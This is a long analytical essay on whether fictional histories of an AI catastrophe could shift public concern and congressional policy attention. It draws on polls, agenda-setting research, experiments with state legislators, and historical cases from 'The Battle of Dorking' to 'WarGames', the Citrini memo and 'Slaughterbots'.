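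Poll results can vary widely even on data centres, a subject on which people have definite opinions. Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and Quinnipiac found 65 per cent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found only 49 per cent opposed, with another 30 per cent neutral. Public opinion may have changed between polls, but the neutral option probably explains part of the gap.

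The majorities shrink much further when people have to rank AI against other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others, yet 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues, who report these results, also say that polls have consistently found around 60 per cent of people concerned about losing control of AI. The essay on extinction as a first sentence cites the same foundation but claims that this concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The two claims cannot both describe answers to the same question, and Trippenbach and colleagues are the safer source because they are the foundation's own researchers.

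*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which combines five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people say preventing human extinction is a priority and deserves far more resources. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 per cent. People can sincerely hold these views and still vote on other issues, such as the cost of living.

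Internet searches show that warnings hold people's attention only briefly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but hardly responded to the British government's AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when people began looking it up in response to newspaper reports that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that searches are a crude measure.

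The incidents of summer 2026 may have changed people's priorities, but no poll found for this period ranks AI against other issues both before and after them. Most participants in the August dial tests had not heard of an incident that had alarmed specialists for weeks, which is a small reason not to assume that priorities changed. In Britain, *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, says that views on AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote". Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Both claims can be true if voters in every party want much the same thing on AI, in which case the issue gives few of them a reason to switch parties.

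### The missing test of a future history

No study found so far has given people a fictional history of a future AI catastrophe and measured its effect on their awareness, worry, support for regulation or view of how important the issue is. Nor has any compared such a history with a forecast of the same events.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to testing a story against an argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarises fears about AI. Another was Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid near-future scenario, and the fourth was a magazine article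 that did not mention existential risk. The readings differ in author, age and subject as well as form, so if one changed the experts' views more than another, the scenario form would be only one possible reason. Experts also arrive with settled views, and Aschenbrenner's scenario is written as a forecast, not a history.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested a one-sentence message written like a story, in which a survivor looks back on a harm: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It performed so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental-health theme. But no reader can become absorbed in 14 words, so the result is evidence against slogans that imitate stories, but little evidence about Growiec's eighteen chapters.

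A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write one chain of events in three versions of equal length: a memoir from 2036, a dated forecast and a plain argument. A fourth group would read about something else. Everyone would answer questions on all four outcomes, including a ranking of AI against issues such as housing and crime, and answer them again a month later. If half the people in the fourth group supported a given law, and a text raised support to 55 per cent, the number of readers per group needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change would be

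n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Four groups of that size come to about 6,240 people, well under the 10,800 whom Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether the memoir has a larger effect than the forecast would probably require more people, because two versions of the same disaster are likely to have similar effects. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 readers for each version to detect a difference of two points between them.

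## What policy attention is, and how lawmakers respond to stories

Researchers who study how lawmakers respond to messages usually write to state legislators, because Congress has only 535 voting members, too few for such an experiment. The fifty state legislatures have about 7,400. The researchers also tend to measure responses that fall well short of passing a law.

*Policy attention* is the time and formal activity that officials give an issue, such as hearings, speeches, staff work and bills. It is distinct from passing laws. Congress can hold hearings on a subject for years without passing anything, and a clause added to a thousand-page spending bill can become law with hardly any attention.

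Policy attention is also distinct from public concern. Kalla's *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators showed no interest in learning what the public thought. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, describes a large multi-state study in which legislators did respond to constituents when choosing issues, but responded more strongly to politically engaged partisans. These findings can both be right, since a legislator may ignore a poll and still notice who turns up at party meetings. On AI, Schiff found in *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022) that experts mostly drove the federal agenda and that the public did not play a key role in drawing attention to social and ethical questions. That work predates ChatGPT, but it is a reason not to expect the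 large majorities in recent polls to lead to a hearing.

Policy attention is also different from a lawmaker's private belief. Outsiders can count speeches, but they can't observe what a lawmaker believes. One senator may think that AI could kill everyone but keep quiet because she expects ridicule. Another may give speeches about the danger without believing in it, because his voters like them.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
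|---|---|---|
| Hearings | A committee's time, with witnesses and a transcript | The chair decides, so other members may not care |
| Floor mentions | How often members raise a subject in debate | A joke about killer robots counts as much as a warning |
| Bills introduced | A specific proposal with named sponsors | Introducing a bill costs little, and most go no further |
| Staff assigned | Time that an office can't spend on anything else | Offices rarely publish who works on what |
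| Letters to companies | A public demand for answers from a named firm | A letter needs no vote or follow-up, and private calls leave no trace |

Bills are the easiest of these to count, but their numbers are among the most likely to be misread. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 in a typical two-year term, and only a few hundred become law. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi says he started from a national database of state AI bills, and concedes that his study was already dated because it stopped in 2022. A raw count also combines bills on deepfakes, hiring software and loss of control over AI, although a future history could plausibly have influenced only the last group.

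Staff time may be the most revealing measure. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, on the aides who come to him for help: "my boss wants to do something on AI. That's all the direction I've gotten". An office like that is already paying attention to AI, but a researcher who counted only bills and hearings would miss it. Researchers testing whether a story had an effect should choose their measures before looking at the results, because at least one of the five will probably have risen anyway.

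### How issues reach the agenda

John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and congressional staff in the late 1970s to find out why some subjects get policymakers' attention and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems, for example because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often long before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. An issue is most likely to get attention when an advocate joins all three streams during a short opening that Kingdon called a *policy window*.

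A future history affects almost only the problem stream. It may convince a senator that AI is dangerous, but it seldom comes with a draft bill and it can't change who chairs the committee. Hammond's aides had a boss who already wanted to act, but they had no proposal. So if a hearing follows a story's publication, it helps to check whether a bill had already been drafted and the chair already wanted to act.

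In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods, while a small circle of specialists, companies and committee members runs it according to a shared understanding of the subject. Then that understanding changes, outsiders become involved, and policy changes rapidly. Nuclear power was one of their main examples. Americans in the 1950s associated it with cheap energy and progress. Critics later connected it with danger and took their case to courts and state regulators, and the industry's support in government collapsed.

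A story's influence is hard to judge because policy attention alternates between quiet periods and bursts. A good story may have no visible effect for years during a quiet period and still contribute to a later change. During a burst, interest leads to more interest, so anyone who published something the year before can claim to have started it, even if their work had little effect.

Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that often come before such bursts. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. For example, Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution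 Act the following year.

An invented catastrophe does not meet Birkland's definition, however vivid it is, because nothing has happened. A story could still affect how people interpret a real event. If members of Congress explained an actual AI incident using a story's phrases and its chain of causes, that would be some evidence of the story's influence. Alarm at the incident would not be evidence of influence, because the incident alone could account for it, as in the August dial tests.

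Attention also fades. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that begins with experts worrying about a problem the public ignores. A dramatic event then produces alarm and optimism that the country can fix it. People gradually learn what they would have to give up to fix the problem, lose interest, and turn to a newer one. A count of speeches in the month after a frightening story would therefore overstate the story's lasting effect. Downs added that agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive it, so a small office set up in that month might matter for decades. The cycle also gives advocates a reason to have their bill ready early, before people work out what they would have to give up to slow AI down.

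### Who gets the blame in a policy story

The *Narrative Policy Framework* is a method for studying the stories people tell in political disputes. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) summarises the parts of these stories as a setting, characters, a plot that connects them, and a resolution, which usually contains the policy the teller wants. The characters are typically victims, villains and heroes. Researchers apply the framework at three levels: the minds of individuals, the groups and coalitions that compete over policy, and the broad narratives of a whole culture.

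In the opening where a Senate committee votes eleven to ten against outside inspectors, the setting is the committee in March 2028, the victims are everyone on Earth, and the moral is to send in the inspectors. The villains are the machine and the eleven senators, and there is no hero. A legislator who reads an ordinary advocacy story can become its hero by passing the bill, but a story that blames Congress casts its readers in Congress as villains, and they can escape that role only by breaking with their colleagues.

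Kent Weaver argued in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters punish losses more reliably than they reward gains. He wrote that politicians protect themselves by keeping a politically dangerous subject off the agenda, redefining it, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, or joining the popular side.

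If lawmakers act to avoid blame, a story that accuses them could influence what they do. A published warning makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew, so a nervous member may want a record of having taken it seriously. The easiest way to create one is to write to a company or ask a question at a hearing. Blame avoidance therefore better explains how an accusing story might produce attention than how it might produce a law, because a law's supporters can be blamed for its drawbacks.

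The accusation could just as easily lead members to do less. If a committee never votes on inspectors, its members have no record of voting against them. Members can also shift responsibility to an agency or point to China. Some will take offence, and with the blame spread across 535 people, each may feel little of it.

Extinction also poses no electoral threat to politicians, because no voters would be left to punish them. If Weaver is right, a senator thinking about reelection should worry more about a disaster that kills 200,000 people and is followed by an election than about one that kills everyone. Most stories written to persuade Congress to act nevertheless depict extinction.

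### An experiment with emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran the experiment on lawmakers closest to this subject. Working with an AI think tank, and having registered their plans in advance, they emailed one of six messages at random to each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each message contained a narrative, expert information or background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

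According to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff sent the emails in late 2021, each with an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December. One narrative was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The expert messages came with fact sheets, and the background messages, which served as the control, linked to the think tank's website. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

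Engagement was 34 per cent higher with a narrative and 28 per cent higher with expert information than with the control message. (The later article rounds the narrative figure to 30.) Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective. Messages about ethics drew as much engagement as messages about the economy, among legislators of both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Far fewer state legislatures are new to AI today, so the same emails might draw less engagement.

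The design has real strengths. The emails went to every state legislator, including the many who would never fill in a survey, and the researchers recorded what offices did, not what they said they would do. But a click is a weak measure of attention, and a weaker one of influence:

- The increases are relative. If 3 in 100 offices had engaged with the control message, a rise of 34 per cent would mean about 4 in 100, or one extra office for every hundred emails.
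- The control email offered little to click on. A person curious about AI has more reason to open a story about a wrongful arrest than a think tank's home page, so the 34 per cent partly measures the appeal of the subject.
- Anyone in the office could have clicked, including an intern. Some email security programs also open links automatically.
- People click on things they find ridiculous. Nothing in the count separates them from the persuaded.

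Attending a webinar is better evidence because it takes an hour, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed a view or drafted a bill. Williams is a real man whose arrest any office could check, and Schiff and Schiff did not test a story about an imagined event.

### What legislators and their staff do with stories

Ross Brownson and colleagues earlier compared stories with data in a trial on breast cancer screening. The trial is one of six in a review by Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016), *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*. In 2009 they sent one of four short policy briefs to legislators, legislative staff and executive officials in six states. Two briefs were built around data and two around a story. In each pair, one brief used statewide figures and the other used local figures. About a third of the recipients, 291 people, responded.

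All three groups found the briefs clear and believable, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, but they differed over which they would use. Staff preferred the story with statewide figures, while legislators preferred the data with statewide figures, the reverse of what an advocate might expect. However, the 291 participants were divided among three jobs and four briefs, so each combination had only about 24 readers, and the differences met the usual threshold for statistical significance by a small margin. Brownson's team asked people how likely they were to use the brief but did not check whether they did.

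Several of the same researchers later studied the question with local officials. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) compared a standard brief on zoning and obesity with one that told stories, one that presented risks in simple numbers, and one that did both. None did significantly better than the others, and 42 per cent of participants said they would probably use the brief they had read. Only 331 of the 7,950 officials invited finished the survey. Those who did are presumably more patient readers than those who didn't, so the share of all officials who would use a brief is likely to be lower than 42 per cent.

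The most discouraging result for storytellers comes from a childcare experiment by Winett and colleagues. In late 2019, 623 state legislators read a plain argument for subsidies, a story making the same case, both, or nothing. The story followed Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two small children. Winett's team then asked the legislators how likely they were, on a seven-point scale, to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate, and ask a staffer for a brief. These questions measured intentions to give an issue policy attention, almost exactly as defined above.

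Legislators who read the story scored 0.36 points lower on these intentions than those who read nothing. They also agreed 0.42 points more with objections to the policies, such as the view that state childcare spending is wasteful. Their support for the policies did not change significantly. The drop in intentions was barely statistically significant, and the researchers ran many comparisons, so chance may have contributed to it. Still, the story did no better than the plain argument on any main outcome, and it did worse on beliefs.

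The same story had worked on the general public that autumn, across party lines. Winett and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Most legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members had voting records to defend, and they also have budgets to balance. Legislators tell stories as part of their job, too, and may recognise the technique when someone uses it on them. If that last reason is right, evidence from ordinary readers, including nearly all the research on absorption in stories, could be misleading about Congress.

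These findings conflict less with the AI email results than they seem to. Schiff and Schiff measured whether a story could get an office's attention, while Winett and colleagues measured what legislators were inclined to do after reading one. A story could well draw attention to a policy but lose support for it. AI was also new to most legislators in 2021 and not associated with either party, whereas childcare subsidies were familiar and divided them sharply. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States "appeared bipartisan", but their title suggests this may not last. As AI becomes an ordinary political issue, the childcare experiment may become the better guide to how legislators respond to stories about it.

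### Five links from a story to a decision

A future history can change what lawmakers do only if someone in a lawmaker's office reads it, believes it, judges the matter urgent, connects it with a feasible action, and then acts, and each of these steps needs its own evidence.

Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other communications a year, according to Noveck's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. That is about 150,000 for each member, or more than 400 a day, and the number of staff has been falling. Dodson and colleagues cite a study in which policymakers said they read in detail only 27 per cent of what they received and never got to 35 per cent. If an aide can describe how a story ends, that shows someone read it, which downloads or a copy on every desk would not. The member may hear only the aide's one-sentence summary, which is unlikely to be absorbing.

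Whether lawmakers believe a story may depend more on who delivers it than on its form. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which expert information had no detectable effect on legislators' positions when it came from lobbyists, but did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer. Legislators surveyed for Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues (2015), *Hearing from all sides*, similarly said that they valued credible, unbiased information in testimony. An advocate might therefore do better to persuade a committee's own staff and let them make the case. Researchers could test belief by asking legislators in confidence how likely they think a catastrophe is, before and after reading the story, and comparing their answers with those of legislators who read something else. Public statements are a poor substitute, because a member may write to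 a company to avoid later blame without believing the story.

**Judged urgent.** *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, found two studies that recommended creating urgency or even shock to catch policymakers' interest. But an official can be shocked by a story and return to other work within the hour. Better evidence of urgency would be a ranking of AI against other business, or an office diary showing what the office had dropped to make room for it. In Dodson's survey, 92 per cent of officials said that data on their own area mattered in choosing what to work on, and the same share said so of constituents' needs. Only 44 per cent said this of their personal interest in the subject. A member who is absorbed by a story about an AI catastrophe may still have no reason to work on the issue, because there are no figures on the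 catastrophe for her district.

Evidence that a lawmaker's attention is **tied to a feasible action** could be that an aide can name the bill and the committee that would handle it, or that the office has asked the legislature's lawyers to draft an amendment. If the aide can say only that somebody ought to do something, the story has raised concern without tying it to an action. The action can be small. For example, a member of the agriculture committee might be able to add a reporting requirement to a bill the committee is already considering.

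**Acted on.** Hearings, bills and letters leave records, but the records don't show what caused the action. If a member cites a story, that is some evidence that it had an effect, although politicians often quote whatever supports a decision they have already made. Drafts and emails showing that a proposal changed after the office read the story would be stronger evidence. Even well-made briefs may have little effect at this stage. Petkovic and colleagues found only two trials that measured whether research summaries affected decisions, and the trials showed little or no difference.

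A story can have some effect even if few members of Congress act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that only half of the members who reach each step go on to the next. Of the 535 members, about 268 would read the story, 134 would believe it, 67 would think it urgent, 33 would see something they could do, and 17 would do it. Those 17 couldn't pass a law on their own, but if one of them chaired a committee, that member could call a hearing.

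Researchers could test the whole chain at once in state legislatures. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a trial during the pandemic in which researchers emailed short briefs to 3,034 state legislators. Those legislators published 24 per cent more social media posts containing the language of COVID-19 research than a comparison group of 1,016. A similar trial could send a future history to half the country's state legislators and a plain argument to the rest, then count AI bills, hearings and letters over the next two years. Because colleagues talk to each other, it would be safer to assign whole legislatures than individual members, but with only fifty legislatures the trial could detect only a large effect.

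## Past cases in which fiction is credited with changing decisions

Nobody has run a trial that follows a story through to a law, so people who believe that fiction moves governments point to famous examples, usually ranging from a Victorian magazine story to a financial newsletter of February 2026. Judging these examples requires knowing who read or watched the work, what they said at the time, what they then decided, and what else influenced them toward the same decision.

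### Invasion stories and the Secret Service Bureau

George Chesney, a British army engineer, published "The Battle of Dorking" anonymously in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871, a few months after the German states had beaten France. In the story, an old man tells his grandchildren how, some fifty years earlier, a German army landed in England, defeated the volunteers at Dorking in Surrey and ended British power. He blames politicians and a complacent public who had ignored plain warnings. Future histories of an AI catastrophe use much the same form with a different enemy.

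The story sold tens of thousands of copies as a pamphlet, and the prime minister, William Gladstone, attacked it in a speech at Whitby that September, complaining that such alarmism made the country look ridiculous abroad and encouraged needless spending. The story clearly got his attention, but it is much harder to find a decision that it changed. The war secretary, Edward Cardwell, was already reforming the army, and his bill to stop officers buying their commissions went to the Commons in February, three months before the story appeared. Prussia's victories had alarmed both Chesney and the reformers, which is enough to explain why the story and the reforms came at about the same time.

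William Le Queux, a journalist and thriller writer, used fiction to campaign for compulsory military service. The *Daily Mail* serialised his *The Invasion of 1910* in 1906 with the support of Field Marshal Lord Roberts, who also wanted conscription. Britain did not introduce it until 1916, during the First World War. Admirers credit Le Queux with the founding of British counter-espionage, for which he had campaigned much less hard. His *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909) described German agents at work all over Britain. In March of that year a government sub-committee began to examine foreign espionage, and in October the government set up the Secret Service Bureau, from which MI5 and MI6 both descend. In its description of a modern edition, Routledge claims that the book "played a major part" in the formation of MI5 and led its officers to hunt for an enemy who did not exist.

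This claim has some merit. James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section, gave the sub-committee a list of suspicious foreigners. Many of the reports came from the public, and some reached him through Le Queux. People who had learned from serials what a German spy looked like reported people who fit the description, and their reports became official evidence. A novelist can evidently influence a committee in this way even if its members haven't read his book.

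Other people were lobbying too. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* describes how a group of civilian strategists, led by Charles Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, visited Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, in June 1907. They brought a long memorandum arguing that a German invasion had become possible and asking for an official inquiry. The new bureau also had to spy on Germany, which a scare about spies in Britain does not explain. Le Queux probably added to the general fear and helped to supply some very bad evidence. The claim for this book is weaker, because it came out in the same year that the sub-committee met, and the people making the claim are selling the book.

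### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence slowly die. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Craig (2023) argues in *‘The Day After’* that the events of that autumn, including President Reagan's viewing of the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

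Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before its broadcast. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October contains the often-quoted remark that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The same entry describes his own reaction as "our having to do all we can to have a deterrent", which was already his policy. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November calls the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and records a plan to "take it over". George Shultz, the secretary of state, would appear on ABC straight after the film and present its horror as a reason to continue existing policy.

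The November entry also offers better explanations for his change of tone. Reagan had talked to Shultz about opening channels to the Soviet leaders, whom he thought so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention. He had also sat through a briefing on the country's plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". Earlier that month, the Soviet military had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for a first strike. The National Security Archive recounts that Reagan described the events as "really scary" when he later learned of this danger. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised so many Soviet officials genuinely feared the United States. The film may have added to these influences, but it is the only one he dismissed in writing at the time, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign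 policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before arms talks resumed.

Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze hoped to reach the public through *The Day After*, ABC's 1983 television film about nuclear war. They got hold of advance copies, organised viewing parties and printed discussion guides, and one of them boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Polls in 1982 had already found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, so there were few people left for the film to persuade. A George Washington University poll found no change in support after the broadcast.

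For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, both before and after the film. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. The film did not change people's views of nuclear arms or start a new movement. The only unexpected result was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

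Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger changes by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought more about nuclear war and were more likely to say they would act against it, but had less faith that their actions would help. Under Witte's model of fear, their intentions should have fallen along with that faith. They may have fallen later, since stating an intention takes little effort and the counts of letters and calls show no wave of activism. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around the film, though other news in those weeks might have had the same effect. Fear of an imminent war was not rising, however. It had peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast, according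 to survey data that Powell cites.

David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that *The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would be like but ignored the more important question of how to prevent one. Because the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, had not proposed a way to prevent nuclear war, Secretary of State George Shultz could present the administration's own to frightened viewers.

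### *WarGames*

Reagan had seen another film about nuclear war, *WarGames*, at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In it, a teenager hacks into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts the Third World War. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs the episode from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

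New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits the film *WarGames* with a White House directive on computer security and America's first law against hacking. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145, came out of fifteen months of memos and studies. Members of Congress watched clips of the film at their hearings, according to New America.

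The CIA's declassified file *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) complicates the story. It contains an early draft of the directive and a cover sheet dated 7 September 1983. A member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw *WarGames*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had written the first draft. Neither the draft nor the cover sheet mentions the film, but officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a presidential directive.

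The cover sheet does record that the rewrite now covered computers, that this changed its scope significantly, and that the NSA's role had become controversial. Computers were also the subject of the film, so the change fits Kaplan's account. But the change could also have come about because the NSA had long wanted authority over computers and saw an old directive open for revision. That August, newspapers were also giving heavy coverage to real teenage hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

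Officials could answer Reagan quickly because specialists had worried about the danger for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, had described it in a 1967 paper that the government largely ignored. In 1980 the screenwriters of *WarGames* rang RAND to check whether their plot was plausible, and reached Ware. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends, and that anyone who dialled the right number could get in. His warning reached the president through their film, sixteen years after his paper.

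There is therefore a good case that the film influenced the timing of the directive, and a weaker case that it influenced the content. Congress was also examining computer security independently. GAO, its auditing office, cites a House subcommittee's report on the subject from April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive. NSDD-145's main provision put the NSA in charge of securing private and civilian computers as well as military ones. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who did not want spies supervising Americans' computers, later got Congress to pass a law overriding that provision.

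### *The Cobra Event*

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel, a deranged scientist tests an engineered virus on New York and Washington. President Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 to discuss bioterrorism, and the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, wrote that he did so "as a result of having read" the novel. According to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), his administration then asked Congress for $300 million to stockpile antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train local authorities.

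Clinton gave his own account the following January, in the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad of the New York Times* (1999). Asked how he had become interested, he listed the attacks on the World Trade Center, the Tokyo subway, Oklahoma City and American embassies in Africa, and then the huge Soviet weapons programmes. Sandy Berger, his national security adviser, had teased him that morning for raising the subject when nobody else was thinking about it, six years earlier, which would be about four years before the novel. Clinton brought up fiction late in his answer, and one of the reporters had to supply the title. He said the book especially interested him because Preston's sources seemed credible. He also recalled a novel about terrorists who shut down the telephone networks, whose title he could not remember.

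A president would rather say that he follows intelligence reports than thrillers, so the order of Clinton's answer proves little. The dates are better evidence that biological weapons were on the agenda before Preston's novel came out. In 1996, Congress passed a law on defence against weapons of mass destruction, and Clinton ordered better surveillance of infectious disease. The novel came out later, though Preston may well have prompted the April meeting, and perhaps a larger budget request.

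Experts doubted that the novel's virus would work. C. J. Peters, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told MIT Technology Review there was "no way in hell it would work". The magazine argued that the money should go to diseases people actually caught. It noted that the Aum Shinrikyo cult had attempted at least nine biological attacks and failed each time, while tuberculosis killed some three million people in 1997 alone. Three years later, somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and the government sent out antibiotics from the new stockpile. Clinton's officials had bought supplies that would help against several agents, so the policy did not depend on the novel's biology being right. A law written to stop one particular fictional machine could fail if the real threat worked differently.

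### Two retrospectives from the future

*The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2014), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is told by a historian looking back, unlike *The Day After* and *The Cobra Event*. The narrator, a Chinese scholar writing in 2393, explains why twentieth- and twenty-first-century societies understood climate change and still failed to stop it. The scholar blames both faith in free markets and scientists who demanded too much proof before speaking plainly. Few books come closer to the kind of account that the title "Why Congress Slept" suggests.

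The book is not commonly credited with prompting a hearing, a bill or a directive. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement the year after it came out, but they had been negotiating since 2011. Oreskes has testified to Congress about climate change, including at a 2019 House hearing on the oil industry's efforts to spread doubt, a subject she had researched in archives for years. The committee wanted her for her work as a historian. This is only one case, and the book may have influenced an official who never said so, but advocates cannot cite it as a success.

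The other example concerns AI. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced office workers, who have stopped spending. Unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citrini and Shah stated that the memo was not a prediction.

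On Monday American shares fell sharply. That afternoon DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Attributions grew more careful as the week went on. A day later Fortune (2026) described the volatility as "seemingly sparked" by the memo, and on Wednesday Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this "may have been the first" market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

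FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) asked whether the fall was about AI. The memo had already circulated among trading desks when people "suddenly cited" it as the cause of a sell-off in the middle of the London afternoon. American exchanges open at 2:30 pm London time, so any other weekend news would fit the timing equally well. DePorre himself described the market as already nervous, and Bloomberg counted several waves of selling over AI in the previous year. The evidence for the memo's effect would be stronger if the companies it named had fallen further than similar companies it left out. The memo probably helped to set off a fall in a market already prone to one, but nobody has shown how much of the fall it caused.

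Even if the memo had a large effect on share prices, that would not show that investors believed the story. A trader who thinks it nonsense may still sell if she expects others to panic. A fall in share prices is also not policy attention, since a trader can act alone and in seconds, while a senator needs a majority. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, did take the memo seriously enough to publish a rebuttal by Thursday.

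In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, for decades a standard example of the power of fiction. He writes that thousands of Americans fled their homes and packed the churches. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few people heard the broadcast, fewer still panicked, and newspapers inflated the story. Accounts of the stock market episode may be exaggerated too.

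### *Slaughterbots* and a treaty

Most of these writers had only a loose idea of what officials should do, but *Slaughterbots* had one specific aim, a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack people without human control. AI researcher Stuart Russell made the short film with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and released it in November 2017. In the film, a salesman shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then kill members of Congress and students. Russell appears at the end to say that there is still time to prevent this.

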